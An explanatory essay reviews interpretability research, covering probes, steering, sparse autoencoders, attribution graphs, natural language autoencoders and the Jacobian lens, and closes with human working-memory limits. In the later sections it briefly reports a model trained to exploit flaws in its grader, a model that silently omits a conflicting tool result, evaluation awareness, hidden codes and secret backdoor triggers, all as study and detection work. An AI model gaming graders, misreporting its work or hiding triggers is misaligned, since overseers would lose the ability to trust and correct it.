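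The board doesn't explain everything the model does. In the second half of the game, the model often computes the correct legal moves before the layer where the full board becomes readable. Nanda and colleagues suspect that it also uses simpler methods for nearly full boards, where most empty tiles are legal moves anyway. But interventions on the board still worked in these positions, so the model seems to use both the board and the simpler methods.

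The board was readable from the same activations with one kind of label but not with the other. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". In their example from physics, a network that computes gravity has a unit equal to the square of the distance between two objects. One could call the unit a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of distance squared, and the second fits Newton's law better. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that people can't understand a network's concept, because someone may have tried the wrong concept. However, Othello is an easy case, since the rules were known and only a few labels were plausible. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tests the Othello result on several other language models.

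### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

Othello-GPT learned only to make legal moves, but DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any person by playing against itself, without any human games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) tested whether it had acquired human concepts. They looked for more than 100 concepts they had programmed themselves, such as having both bishops, and for others from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine with formulas for concepts such as king safety and mobility. Their linear probes could use only a small share of the 16,384 activations in each layer.

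Many of the probes successfully predicted their concepts. Once AlphaZero had completed 64,000 of its million training steps, probes on the tenth of the 20 layers and on every later layer explained over 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score of a position. Probes could also predict whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, and did so better in later layers. As controls, McGrath and colleagues trained some probes on the raw board and others to predict random numbers instead of concepts.

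Other concepts were hard to read, especially those about pawns. This may be because a board usually has more pawns than other pieces, so a probe that can use only a few activations misses some pawns. Some concepts were readable in early layers but much less so in later ones. The network may discard such information after using it, or keep it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

Some of the probes' mistakes were also informative. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the predicted score differed most from Stockfish's. In all 12 where the prediction was more favourable to White, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can leave this out because Stockfish searches further ahead during an exchange of pieces. AlphaZero's search works differently, so its network has to account for the capture and would lack useful information if it matched the human formula perfectly.

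McGrath and colleagues say that their probes show only correlation. A probe might detect something that usually occurs with the human concept instead of the concept itself, and testing it on new positions wouldn't reveal the mistake if the two also occur together there. It is also hard to change one chess concept at a time. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check. The evidence is therefore weaker than for Othello-GPT, where interventions confirmed what the probes found. A later study, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), looked for AlphaZero concepts that people did not already have.

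### The same direction on new prompts

A related test in language models is whether a direction found with one set of examples works on others. Steering adds a direction to a model's activations to produce more of some behaviour. The direction is the average difference between activations with and without that behaviour. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering on 36 sets of two-choice questions about a chatbot's behaviour and personality. Steering worked on average for many behaviours, but its effect varied from question to question, and it sometimes reduced the behaviour it was meant to increase. Tan and colleagues had also reported in 2024 that steering often failed when the prompts changed.

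Braun found that steering was more reliable when examples with and without the behaviour were well separated along the steering direction, which is also when a linear probe does well. Seven types of prompt gave seven different directions for the same behaviour, and they worked about equally well, so it is hard to call any one of them the model's representation of that behaviour. Braun thinks a single direction is often too simple to capture a behaviour. The experiments used Llama 2, a model from 2023. They tested whether the directions could control the model, so a probe might still be able to detect a behaviour along a direction that steers badly on new prompts.

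### Labels for single units

A probe can combine thousands of activations. Finding a concept in a single unit would be a stronger result, since a connection between two meaningful units is the easiest kind of weight to read. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compared the units of image classifiers with a fixed list of over 1,000 visual concepts, from colours to objects such as lamps. People had marked where each concept appeared in a large set of images. For each unit, Bau and colleagues marked the 0.5% of positions with the highest activation and measured the overlap with each concept:

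$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{area marked for both}}{\text{area marked for either}}$$

A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if the overlap was above 0.04, which is a low threshold. If a unit marks 100 pixels and lamps cover 100, they need to share only 8, because 8 divided by the 192 pixels covered in total is 0.042.

Bau and colleagues also tested whether individual units match concepts better than random directions do. They applied a random rotation to the activations of a 256-unit layer and adjusted the next layer to compensate, so that the network's output stayed the same. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. This is good evidence that concepts in these networks align with individual units much more often than they would by chance, perhaps because of functions like ReLU.

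Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, accepts that the match isn't random but finds the numbers unimpressive. Even the best examples in the paper overlap by no more than 30%. In the most interpretable network, only a small fraction of units pass the threshold, and only about a quarter of the concepts have a unit, while "airplane" has up to 37. Some of this is due to the measure. A unit marks only 0.5% of positions, so its overlap with a concept that covers 5% of them can't be more than about 10%, even if the unit is never wrong. This limit doesn't explain why "airplane" has so many units.

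Language models have no comparable list of marked concepts, so researchers had a language model write the labels. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) showed GPT-4 pieces of text together with a unit's activations and asked for a short description. GPT-4 then predicted the activations from the description alone, and each description's score was the correlation between predicted and real activations. They scored descriptions for all 307,200 units of a version of GPT-2. The vast majority scored poorly. Roughly 1,700, or 0.6%, scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI described most of those units as not very interesting.

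Even the high scores were misleading. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, audited 300 of the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. On average, units were active on only 64% of the text that fitted their descriptions, and only 50% of the text that activated them fitted. One unit labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" and on text about Philadelphia, but not on "Thursday".

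Such a label can score well because the test uses only ten examples, five with high activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a unit responds only to "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the five random texts have only a 0.5% chance of exposing the mistake. EleutherAI, a research group, points out that the score is also biased towards labels that are too broad. It tests labels by asking a language model which whole passages should activate the feature.

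Huang and colleagues also tested the labels by changing the units' activations. For a unit with a label about years, for example, one can give the model "The year after 2023 is", replace the unit's activation with its value for another year, and see whether the answer changes to match. They found little or no sign that the units had the effects their labels implied.

### Concepts without units of their own

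Freiesleben thinks that the mistake lies in looking for concepts in single units. On his account, part of a network represents a concept only if it meets two conditions. It has to be active when the concept applies, and removing or changing it has to affect the network's use of the concept. He argues that networks probably do learn some human concepts. One can take a network trained on one set of images and adapt it to a new task with little data, so it must have learned something that is useful beyond the original images. In some image classifiers, adding the direction for a colour such as red to the activations also changes how readily they recognise fire engines. (He thinks networks learn many concepts that people don't use as well.)

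He finds the evidence for single units much weaker. In a follow-up to Network Dissection, removing units lowered accuracy on the affected class by only about 8% on average, though by 50% in one case. Other researchers trained networks with a penalty on units that respond to one class more than others, and some of the networks became more accurate. Since a network can do without such units, it is doubtful that they are how it stores concepts.

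The small effect of removing units is not conclusive. If 37 units jointly detect airplanes, removing one should make little difference. Freiesleben only predicts that removing all 37 would also do little harm. And in sparse models, where connections are scarce, training can produce single units that represent fairly clear concepts, such as verbs of speech.

For ordinary language models, however, the audit by Huang and colleagues strongly supports him. They trained linear probes to predict whether a text fitted a label, using either units with similar labels or units chosen at random. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a single unit with a similar label scored 0.60 and a random one 0.29. With 16 units, the scores were 0.73 and 0.69, so random units did nearly as well as those with similar labels. Othello-GPT's representation of the board also fits his account. The directions for "mine" and "yours"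 meet both of his conditions, and each is a combination of the 512 numbers in the residual stream.

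## How readable are the features found without human labels?

A probe can find only the concepts that somebody thinks to test. A sparse autoencoder doesn't have this limit because it learns its own large set of features. It is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few of those features.

### Rewriting an activation

As Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, explain, a sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes a vector of activations $x$, computes one weighted sum for every feature, and applies a function such as ReLU:

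$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

The number $z_j$ is the activation of feature $j$. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction $d_j$ by that number and adds up the results:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_j z_j\, d_j + b_{\text{dec}}$$

There are typically 16 to 64 times as many features as there are numbers in $x$, so that features in superposition can each have a direction of their own. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible, on average over a large body of text:

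$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

The squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction error. The rest is the sparsity penalty, which is $\lambda$ times the sum of the active features' activations.

The triangle of penguin, violin and Tuesday shows why the penalty is necessary. Suppose an autoencoder has learned the directions (1, 0) for penguin, (−0.5, 0.87) for violin and (−0.5, −0.87) for Tuesday, and receives the vector for a violin. Setting violin to 1 and the others to 0 reproduces it perfectly. But the three directions add up to zero, so raising every activation by 0.5 produces the same vector. The activations are then 0.5 for penguin, 1.5 for violin and 0.5 for Tuesday, which is much harder to read. They add up to 2.5 instead of 1, so the penalty pushes the autoencoder towards the simpler version.

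The penalty also has side effects. With $\lambda$ at 0.2, the best activation for the violin is 0.9 instead of 1, because the last tenth would add more penalty than it would remove error. The penalty can also favor merging two concepts. A penguin and a violin together give the vector (0.5, 0.87), which also has length 1. Separate features for the two need a total activation of 2, while a single feature for "penguin with violin" needs only 1. If the pair is common enough, the autoencoder may learn that feature even though the network doesn't have it.

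Newer designs often drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest activations. This removes the first problem but not the second, because merging two features into one still leaves room for another activation.

### Writing and scoring labels

An autoencoder may have millions of features, so language models usually label them and score each label by using it to predict the feature's activations. GPT-4 did much the same for single neurons in GPT-2.

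*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson et al., 2025) describes a test called fuzzing, which takes less computation. Each passage has some tokens marked, and the feature is active on the marked tokens in only some of the passages. A language model uses the feature's label to pick out the correctly marked passages. The score is the probability that it ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect label gives 1.

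In early work, researchers found features for DNA sequences and legal terminology in small transformers. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained autoencoders with up to about 34 million features on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's main models, and called the features "generally interpretable". One feature represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and others represented errors in code or excessive praise. Many were active on the same concept in several languages and in both text and images. When asked for the best way to get to a shop down the street, the model normally suggested walking. After the researchers set a feature for transit infrastructure to five times its normal maximum, it suggested walking across a bridge.

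In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce these findings with public autoencoders for Llama 3.1, an open model with eight billion weights. They adopted Freiesleben's two conditions for representing a concept, one about when a feature is active and the other about what changing it does. Labels come only from text that activates a feature, so a label can meet the first condition and still be wrong about what changing the feature does.

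Extracting features and steering with them both worked in basic cases, but steering depended heavily on the layer, the strength and the context. Features on similar themes were also hard to tell apart. This is not very surprising, because nothing in training prevents two features from being almost the same. The paper's title refers to another kind of failure, a coffee feature that is active on coffins. The two words share their first four letters and little else, which suggests that the feature may respond partly to spelling. If so, the label "coffee" is short and names a familiar concept, but it fails to predict when the feature is active on new inputs.

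Claude 3 Sonnet's weights are not public, so Ronge and his co-authors had to assume that similar models learn similar features. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about Anthropic's features, but they show that good examples, which are easy to find among millions of features, are a poor guide to the rest.

### Good scores for random networks

Heap and colleagues tested how feature labels score when a model has learned nothing. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and replaced the weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread. They then trained autoencoders on the activations of both the original and the random models, and had a language model label and score 100 features from each autoencoder.

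In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Heap and colleagues also tested a control version in which each token got a new random vector every time it appeared. There the labels did about as well as guessing, so the overlap was not due to the test giving everything a high score.

The difference between the control and the random networks helps explain why features from a random network can have accurate labels. A random network still turns the word "penguin" into the same vector each time, and later layers preserve that regularity. An autoencoder can detect it as a feature for "penguin", and that label will be accurate. But the label describes only the input text, and would have been just as accurate before the network learned anything.

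To look for something the scores had missed, the researchers used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation spread over different tokens. Entropy is 0 bits for a feature active on only one token and 3 bits for one spread evenly over eight. It stayed low in random models but rose in the later layers of trained ones, as one would expect if features there stand for more abstract things. A feature for "the word *penguin*" can get as high a label score as one for "flightless birds", although only the second is likely to be a product of training.

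In some cases, scores do separate trained networks from random ones. The gap was wider in the smallest Pythia models, and Anthropic's first autoencoder paper found a clear difference in a one-layer transformer. Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extract far more structure from trained chess networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is a special case, because its concepts are already rare and tied to particular words before a network processes them.

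Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, and autoencoders with 73,728 features. In one version, the features' directions were fixed at random values. In another, the encoder's weights were fixed at random values, so chance determined what each feature responded to. In a third, each direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

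| Test | Fully trained | With random parts |
|---|---|---|
| variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| label score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| predicting a concept from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| making a targeted change to the output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Making parts of the autoencoder random barely lowered its scores on any of these tests. In the third version, the cosine similarity limit of 0.8 lets each direction turn at most 37 degrees from its random start. Two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space are nearly always close to 90 degrees apart, so they can't meet if each turns by only 37 degrees. So two such autoencoders with different random starts would have no features in common, yet both could score nearly as well as a fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues also cite several studies in which ordinary autoencoders were sensitive to their random starting values. High scores are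 therefore not enough to determine which of several different sets of features belongs to the network.

### What the autoencoder leaves out

Variance explained measures how much of the activations an autoencoder reproduces:

$$1 - \frac{\text{average of } \|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\text{average of } \|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. A score of 0 means doing no better than always predicting the average, and 1 is perfect. At 0.85, the autoencoder's features leave 15% of the variance unexplained.

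Even the part of the activations that an autoencoder reproduces may be divided into the wrong features. To test this, Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four kinds of autoencoder the right number of features and level of sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four explained about 71% of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

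A TopK autoencoder keeps a fixed number of features active for every input. When all the true features were equally common, it recovered 99.9% of them, while another design that fixes only the average number over many inputs recovered 3 out of 3,200. A small change in how training enforces sparsity can evidently determine whether an autoencoder finds the true features. With real activations, the true features are unknown, so researchers can't choose a design by checking which one recovers them.

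Adding more features may help, since Templeton's team thought that even 34 million might be orders of magnitude too few for Claude 3 Sonnet. But an autoencoder with one feature for every input in its training data would produce perfect reconstructions without explaining anything.

### Are all features directions?

In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind's interpretability team distinguishes two claims that researchers often treat as one. The weak claim is that networks use directions to represent some or many of their features, and the strong claim is that they represent all or nearly all of their features this way.

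Smith adds the assumption that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand by itself. Only the strong claim and this assumption together imply that a big enough catalogue of labelled features would completely describe a network. He thinks some of the field's strategies depend on this, such as listing every feature in a model and checking whether each one is safe.

The weak claim has good support, for instance from the interventions on "mine" and "yours" in Othello-GPT, which don't depend on label scores.

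Representations of the days of the week are a problem for the strong claim. Joshua Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models place the days around a circle, and the months around another. With seven days, neighbours are 360/7 = 51.4 degrees apart. If Monday is at angle zero, the positions are:

| Day | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
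| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

A person can read the two coordinates only together, as a position in the week. The first is the same for Tuesday and Sunday, and the second separates Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday from Friday, Saturday and Sunday. The coordinates also make it easy to add days. Moving two days ahead is a turn of 102.9 degrees from any starting day, so two days after Saturday comes out as Monday without a special rule for the end of the week. Months work the same way, in steps of 30 degrees.

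An autoencoder could give each day of the week its own direction. The labels would be excellent, but they would leave out that Tuesday is next to Wednesday, which the circle shows. Smith compares such catalogues to a naming scheme in a story by Jorge Luis Borges, in which a character gives every number its own name and so loses the system that makes numbers useful. In a similar example from Smith, a network might represent three colours and three shapes with six features, while a large enough autoencoder learns nine, one for each combination.

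Most of the strong claim would survive if a feature could have two or three dimensions, but Smith's other objections would remain. A network might use a direction as a counter for some internal procedure, much as a program counts its passes through a loop. That would be a real feature with a clear role, but no description in terms of the input or output would fit it. Some knowledge may also have no feature at all. Smith, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, calls such knowledge tacit. For example, a chess network may always move knights correctly because of how its weights work together, without any activation that represents the rule. Ramsey and colleagues faced the same possibility when they asked where Network A stored the belief that dogs have fur.

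Korznikov and colleagues made artificial data in which every feature was a direction, and most of the autoencoders still missed over 90% of the features. The failures of autoencoders on real networks are therefore compatible with the strong claim. Their successes don't establish it, because random directions also score well. The circles are better evidence, and they count against the strong claim as Smith states it, though only for a few concepts.

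### From features to circuits

A single feature represents a concept at most. Only the effect of one feature on another can represent a statement, as when the component for NBC and Fox strengthens one for news. Circuit tracing, which Anthropic researchers applied to Claude models in 2025, follows these effects through a whole network for one prompt at a time.

To build an attribution graph, researchers first replace the layers of ordinary units with a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder reproduces the activations it receives, whereas a transcoder takes a layer's input and produces the layer's output, again using only a few active features. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about Michael Jordan. Features for "Michael Jordan" and "sport" become active in different layers, and together they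 activate a feature for a discussion of basketball. Researchers then estimate how strongly each active feature raises or lowers later features and the final answer, and draw these effects as a graph.

Attribution graphs can explain behaviour that otherwise looks strange. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. In the attribution graph, features for "ends in 91" were active while the model was reading the problem, before it used the tool. When it wrote its report, it attended to both its own answer and the tool's, but more strongly to its own.

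An attribution graph gives a short explanation in ordinary concepts, but only for one prompt. It has the same problems as the features it connects, and a wrong label at one point makes the explanation wrong from there on. Whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce has no label at all. The graphs also take skill to read. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs "don't speak for themselves", although Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes work on a new kind of sparse autoencoder.

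### Turning activations into text

A natural language autoencoder replaces the list of features with a few paragraphs of English. It uses two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description of the activation. The second, the reconstructor, receives only that description and produces an estimate of the original activation. If the estimate is close, the description must contain much of the information in the activation.

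The verbalizer and the reconstructor train together. The reconstructor learns in the ordinary way, by comparing its output with the original. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, and its reward is higher when the reconstructor makes a smaller error from its text. Variance explained, the measure also used for sparse autoencoders, reached 0.6 to 0.8 in the models that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated.

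This reward does not require the text to make sense to people. In early runs, the two models sometimes began producing garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving. The researchers prevented this by first training both models on summaries written by another Claude model, which alone brought variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4. They also penalised the verbalizer for straying too far from its earlier style. To check for a hidden code, they paraphrased the finished texts, shuffled their points or translated them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

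The texts can also guide interventions. Opus 4.6 received the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, and normally ended the second line with "rabbit". The text for the line break, before the model began the second line, already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text, along with related words, and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. Adding the difference between the two to the model's own activation removed "rabbit" and made "mouse" or "house" the most common endings. This worked about half the time, and some of the other endings made little sense.

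In another case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The texts mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and even before the only obvious cue, the word "vodka". The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples that paired a question translated into English with an answer left in its original language.

However, the texts contain many false claims, and further training does not reduce them. For example, the text for a passage on Korean historical records named a source that the passage never mentioned. Claims about the general subject were right more often than claims about details, and claims repeated at neighbouring words were more reliable than those that appeared once. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

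These checks are possible because anyone can compare a claim about the passage with the passage. Nobody can directly check a claim that the model suspects it is being tested, which is one of the things the researchers most wanted to detect. They could only check whether such claims became more or less frequent when they should. They examined 16 sets of test questions and tasks, looking at texts from 50 points in each answer. In ten of the sets, over 5% of answers had at least one text that mentioned a test, and in seven of those ten the answers themselves never mentioned one. The share was 4% for ordinary coding sessions, and it tended to be lower when test questions were more realistic.

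The strongest practical result comes from a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers. An AI agent investigating this model could discover the cause of this behavior with a natural language autoencoder, even without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. But the verbalizer, the part of the natural language autoencoder that writes the descriptions, began as a copy of the model under investigation, so some of what it wrote may have come from its own knowledge.

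That possibility applies to every text, because a verbalizer is a whole language model and can infer things that are not in the activation, or present a correct guess as if it had read it there. It doesn't show which part of the activation led to which claim. The method also describes activations at one point, but not how the network computed them. Between 20% and 40% of the variance remains unexplained, and some of it may be impossible to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a secret trigger built into a model, which other methods can detect but the model may be unable to describe.

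This method comes closer than any other to the thought log that Chalmers proposed, because it produces statements instead of a list of concepts. The texts are easier to read than sparse features, but they are also harder to trust.

### Words a model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, a method that starts from the model's vocabulary. For each token, it finds the direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later.

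A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. If raising the first number in an activation by 0.01 raises the third number in the final layer by 0.02, the entry for that pair is 2. These rates differ from one text to another, so the researchers averaged them over 1,000 texts and over all current and later positions:

$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}} \quad \text{for } t' \ge t$$

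Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation in layer $\ell$ at position $t$. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$, and then by the matrix that normally produces the output scores, gives a ranked list of words. Averaging is meant to separate a direction's general tendency to make a word more likely from its effect in one sentence.

The lens often shows words that are in neither the prompt nor the answer. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it shows "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Swapping the directions for "spider" and "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step like this one, the swap produced the right new answer 70% of the time. This further supports Smith's weak claim, since a direction with a simple name takes part in the computation.

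About 25 of these directions are active at once, and "J-space" is the researchers' name for the activations that such small combinations can produce. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the activations, but it affects the model's answers much more than that share suggests. To show this, the researchers trained probes for the unspoken steps without using the lens, then split each probe's direction into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the inside parts changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for the outside parts. The 28% fell to 6% when they also held the relevant J-space values fixed.

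This makes the 15% that sparse autoencoders leave unexplained look more serious. If less than a tenth of the variance can control the answers to such questions, an autoencoder could reproduce most of the activations and still miss something the model depends on.

The J-space matters for some tasks and not others. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish while the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. So the model must also represent the language outside the J-space, and it uses that representation for writing.

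Removing the ten strongest directions at each position, over a wide range of layers, had a similar effect. The model still did well on multiple-choice questions and could judge whether a review was positive, but its accuracy on questions that required an unwritten intermediate step fell almost to zero. Its performance on arithmetic problems fell much less if it could write out its working, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text. Anthropic describes the J-space as unnecessary for most of what a language model does, including speaking fluently and recalling simple facts.

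The lens therefore leaves most of the network uninterpreted. Over 90% of the variance lies outside the J-space, as do the great majority of sparse autoencoder features. Many of those features deal with grammar and bookkeeping. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens gives mostly noise, and the researchers can't tell whether those layers contain nothing to find or the lens fails to detect what is there. The lens can also name only single-token concepts, so it may miss a concept that takes three words to express.

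The lens's output is readable partly because the method searches for directions tied to words, so it can't show what share of a network's concepts people would understand. The lens also finds only the concept "spider", not the statement "spiders have eight legs", which the later layers apply to that concept. When "spider" was replaced with "ant", the later layers produced the right number of legs for an ant, so that knowledge must be in their weights, which the lens does not read.

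## How many properties and how much nesting can a person hold in mind?

A rule, a label or a paragraph of English explains something only to a person who can take it in. Psychologists' best-known estimate of how much a person can take in is seven. George Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), the source of that number, describes several different limits of about seven.

### From seven to four

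One of the limits of about seven that Miller described is on how many things a person can tell apart. In one experiment, listeners identified tones by number. They rarely made mistakes with four tones but often did with five or more. However many tones there were, their answers conveyed at most about 2.5 bits, enough to distinguish about six tones.

Another kind of experiment tests memory. People can repeat about seven random digits after hearing them once, which is about 23 bits at 3.3 bits per digit. If 23 bits were the limit, people could repeat 23 zeros and ones, but only two or three words from a list of 1,000, at 10 bits each. They can actually repeat about nine zeros and ones, or about five words, so the number of items matters much more than how much information each one carries. Miller called these items chunks. He suspected that the two kinds of experiment gave similar numbers through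 a "pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence".

The estimate of seven for memory is probably too high, because people can rehearse and group what they hear. Someone who hears 4, 9, 2, 7, 1, 5, 8 can silently repeat the digits or group them into 492 and 7158, so recalling seven digits doesn't mean holding seven chunks. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, collected experiments that make rehearsal and grouping difficult. In some, people see too many things at once to rehearse them, and in others they repeat one word over and over while they look or listen. Cowan also included experiments that find the number of items at which people suddenly become slower or less accurate, and indirect evidence such as people's tendency to recall long lists in clusters of about four. Across these methods, the average limit is about four chunks. A later review by Cowan, *The Magical Mystery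 Four*, gives a range of three to five for young adults.

Cowan defines a chunk as a group of concepts that are strongly associated with one another and much more weakly associated with anything else in use at the time. The letters FBICBSIBMIRS are four chunks to someone who recognises the FBI, CBS, IBM and the IRS, and up to 12 to someone who doesn't. This makes the limit hard to apply outside the laboratory, because you have to know what a person has already learned to count their chunks.

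### Judging properties and relating them

People can take in more than four properties at once, even if they can hold only four chunks in mind. They recognise thousands of objects and words, which differ in many ways at once, and Miller described an experiment that shows how. Irwin Pollack and Lawrence Ficks played tones that varied in six ways, including pitch, loudness and location, with five possible values for each. Listeners rated all six. Their answers conveyed 7.2 bits, enough to distinguish about 150 tones, but only 1.2 bits per property, slightly more than a yes-or-no answer can convey. When the tones varied in eight ways, with two values for each, the answers conveyed 6.9 of the possible 8 bits.

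So people can take in eight properties at once if they can judge each one separately and roughly. Miller guessed that the limit was around ten but admitted he had no evidence for this.

Statements usually relate properties to one another, which is harder than holding them in mind separately. In *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998) proposed measuring the difficulty of a mental step by how many variables a person must relate to complete it. For example, "An ostrich is larger than a sparrow" relates two things, and "Speed is distance divided by time" relates three.

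Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, then used statistical interactions to look for the largest number of variables people can manage. Two variables interact when the effect of one depends on the other. Suppose people rate fresh chocolate cake 6 and frozen chocolate cake 5, but fresh carrot cake 8 and frozen carrot cake 4. Freshness adds 1 point for chocolate cake and 4 points for carrot cake, a difference of 3 points. In a three-way interaction, that difference would depend on a third variable, such as whether the cakes have icing.

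The participants were 30 academics and graduate students with experience of this kind of data. They saw bar graphs of invented results on everyday topics and had to complete a partial description of each graph so that it matched. Every variable had two values, so a three-way interaction took eight bars and a four-way interaction took 16. The researchers compared a four-way interaction with a pair of three-way ones so that the amount of reading would be about the same.

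The University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005) reports that people's accuracy and speed fell significantly from three variables to four, and that with five variables they did no better than chance. With four variables, participants made comments such as "Everything fell apart and I had to go back".

The study is good evidence that even trained people struggle to relate more than four variables at once. But it doesn't separate the number of variables from the depth of nesting. A two-way interaction is a difference between differences, and each further variable adds another level, so a person who fails at five variables may be failing because of the added nesting.

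### How hard a concept is to learn

Experiments on concept learning come closer to separating the two, because researchers can make the rule more complicated without changing the number of properties.

With $n$ yes-or-no properties, there are $2^n$ kinds of case. A concept includes or excludes each kind, so there are $2^{2^n}$ possible concepts. Three properties give eight kinds of case and 256 concepts. Four properties give 65,536 concepts, and five give about 4.3 billion.

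In 1961 Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins studied the concepts that include exactly four of the eight cases. There are 70 of these, but only six types, because many differ only in which property plays which part or in whether "yes" and "no" are swapped. The table gives an example of each type, using animals that may or may not fly, swim and sing. Each length is the number of times properties appear in a formula made of "and", "or" and "not".

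| Type | The concept includes an animal that | Length in Feldman's study | Shortest length |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | does not fly | 1 | 1 |
| II | flies and swims, or does neither | 4 | 4 |
| III | neither flies nor sings, or sings but does not swim | 6 | 4 |
| IV | does at most one of the three | 6 | 5 |
| V | flies if it both swims and sings, and otherwise does not fly | 6 | 6 |
| VI | does exactly two of the three, or none | 10 | 10 |

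People found type I easiest, then type II. Types III, IV and V were about equally difficult, and type VI was the hardest. Although it isn't obvious from the formulas, types III, IV and V each contain three of the four cases that do not fly and one that does, so a learner has to remember the rule "does not fly" and two exceptions.

Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, noticed that the lengths in the third column match the order of difficulty. He then tested 41 types of concept with three or four properties. Participants saw drawings of amoebas that differed in the number, size, shape and shading of their nuclei, with the members of an invented species separated from the others. After 10 to 20 seconds, they had to classify every amoeba from memory. They made more mistakes on concepts with longer formulas, and fewer when the species contained less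 than half of the amoebas. Together the two effects explained about half of the variation in accuracy.

Feldman's result is weaker than it looks. In *The acquisition of Boolean concepts*, Goodwin and Johnson-Laird (2013) point out that some of his formulas were not the shortest possible, as the last column of the table shows, and that the correct lengths predict difficulty much less well. Nearly 20 percentage points of the variation he explained came from whether a concept had fewer members than non-members. His method also allowed only "and", "or" and "not". Adding "either but not both" shortens some formulas and again makes the predictions worse.

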